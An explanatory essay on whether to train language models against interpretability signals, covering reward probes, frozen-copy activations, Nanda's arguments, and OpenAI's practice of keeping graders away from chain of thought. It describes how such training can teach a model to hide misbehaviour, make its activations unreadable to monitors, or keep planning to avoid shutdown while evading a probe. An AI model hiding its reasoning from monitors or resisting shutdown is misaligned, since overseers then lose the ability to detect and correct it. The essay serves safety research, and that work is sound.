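The reward probes still worked after about 360 steps of training in which they read another model's activations. When the researchers used them to choose among corrections, the results were about equally good whether the probes read the original model's activations or the trained model's. Goodfire's web page on the work, also titled *Features as Rewards*, concludes that changing behaviour is far easier than changing representations. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it offered no reward for changing representations alone. To compare the two kinds of change, researchers would have to reward the model for what the probes read in its own activations.

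Prasad and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, saying that further optimisation might change the result. The comparison of activation sources also comes from a single training run.

A frozen copy is seriously limited as a way to detect hidden motives, because its activations show how the original model would process the text, which may differ from what the trained model was computing when it wrote the text. This is enough for judging whether a correction is accurate. But if the model acquires a new goal during training and its text doesn't reveal the goal, the copy's activations won't reveal it either. To reward a model for its actual reasons, a developer has to read the activations of the model in training, which restores the incentive that the frozen copy was meant to remove.

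### Which signals to train on

In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, Neel Nanda argues that researchers should study these methods, including those that read the model being trained. All training rewards an imperfect proxy for what the developer wants, and he sees no fundamental reason to accept this for outputs but forbid it for internals. Some things may also be easier to specify using internals, such as whether the model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

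He expects training to find whichever solution is easiest to learn. The signal has to be very robust if a model can do well only by defeating it, but if another good solution is available, the signal only needs to be harder to defeat than that solution is to learn. Goodfire's task offered such a solution, because a model that doesn't know a fact can always retract the claim, whereas the cheating model in the coding example has no honest way to pass.

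Nanda is more worried about retraining a probe regularly during training, say every 100 steps, than about training against a single frozen probe. After training against a frozen probe, a researcher can probably train a new one that works. With regular retraining, each new probe picks up whatever the model's activations still reveal, and the next steps train against that too, so the model may end up with representations that no probe can read. A commenter objected that if retraining has restored a probe once, it will probably do so again. Nanda replied that every round puts more pressure on the model to become harder to read.

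A target model's activations drift as it trains, so an old explainer may become less accurate. Updating the explainer can correct for this and makes the training signal more effective, but it may also do more damage.

Other researchers would judge each signal by how well it captures the thinking behind the behaviour. Suppose a model plans to avoid being shut down. A probe might detect a direction in the activations that often accompanies such plans, but training could remove that direction while the model kept planning. If the signal instead tracked the computation that does the planning, the model couldn't disguise it without planning worse. The result also depends on how strong the training pressure is and whether the unwanted behaviour is essential to what the model is trying to do. Current explainers would struggle to meet this standard, since they often recover nearby text or make up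 details.

Opponents argue that developers should keep interpretability out of training so that it remains a valid test. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a survey of the debate, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 warning that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." It also quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who in 2025 called training on interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique". Researchers have found that training against a monitor can teach a model to hide misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

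One commenter on Nanda's post argues that a developer who trains on outputs can still check the written reasoning that led to them, and the activations behind that reasoning, but training on the activations leaves no earlier stage to check. If the bad behaviour then seems to disappear, the developer can't tell whether the model has improved or its activations have become misleading. The commenter also worries that companies will adopt any useful method until someone proves it harmful, and thinks the burden of proof should be reversed.

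Nanda answers that interpretability consists of many tools, and that training against a probe might leave Activation Oracles intact, though he says he doesn't know whether it would. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to be the final test of a model, since he knows of no lie detector he would trust.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends a compromise in which developers train on some signals and reserve others for evaluation. It is hard to choose signals that don't fail together. A developer might train on a probe and reserve an unrelated explainer for evaluation, but both would read the same activations. The explainer would help if the model had only learned to evade that particular probe, but if training had removed the evidence from the activations, neither would detect the problem.

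Developers can also use an explainer's reports without turning them into a reward. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian, its autoencoder's descriptions led researchers to badly translated training examples. A developer can correct such examples directly. But a developer who keeps adjusting the data and retraining until the reports no longer show a problem is slowly training on the reports.

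### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

AI companies already face a similar choice with the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI proposes requiring developers to document their safety measures before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its initial guidelines recommend that automated graders not see the model's chain of thought, as The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This is meant to stop models from learning to evade monitors that read the chain of thought. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model.

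In the objective, this sets λ to zero for any score based on the reasoning. The task reward still changes the weights that produce the reasoning, so the reasoning can drift, but no grader rewards it for looking innocent. The same rule applied to activations would let an explainer raise alarms during training but keep its score out of the reward. A developer who wanted a reward from a frozen copy could give the copy only the final answer, since including the reasoning would mean grading the reasoning indirectly.

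OpenAI seems to use its activation monitors mainly as alarms. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that check the activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. When an alert indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

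Keeping a monitor out of training also takes care. In some of OpenAI's training runs, graders accidentally saw the reasoning. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI reported evidence that made it less concerned about these particular incidents, but it still expects that enough pressure on the reasoning would make it harder to monitor. Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

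In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it tests, both during training and before release, how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour. Developers could test explainers similarly, by giving the explained model a known hidden instruction at intervals and checking whether the explainer still finds it. A falling success rate would be a warning, but a steady one would show only that the explainer can still detect that kind of instruction.
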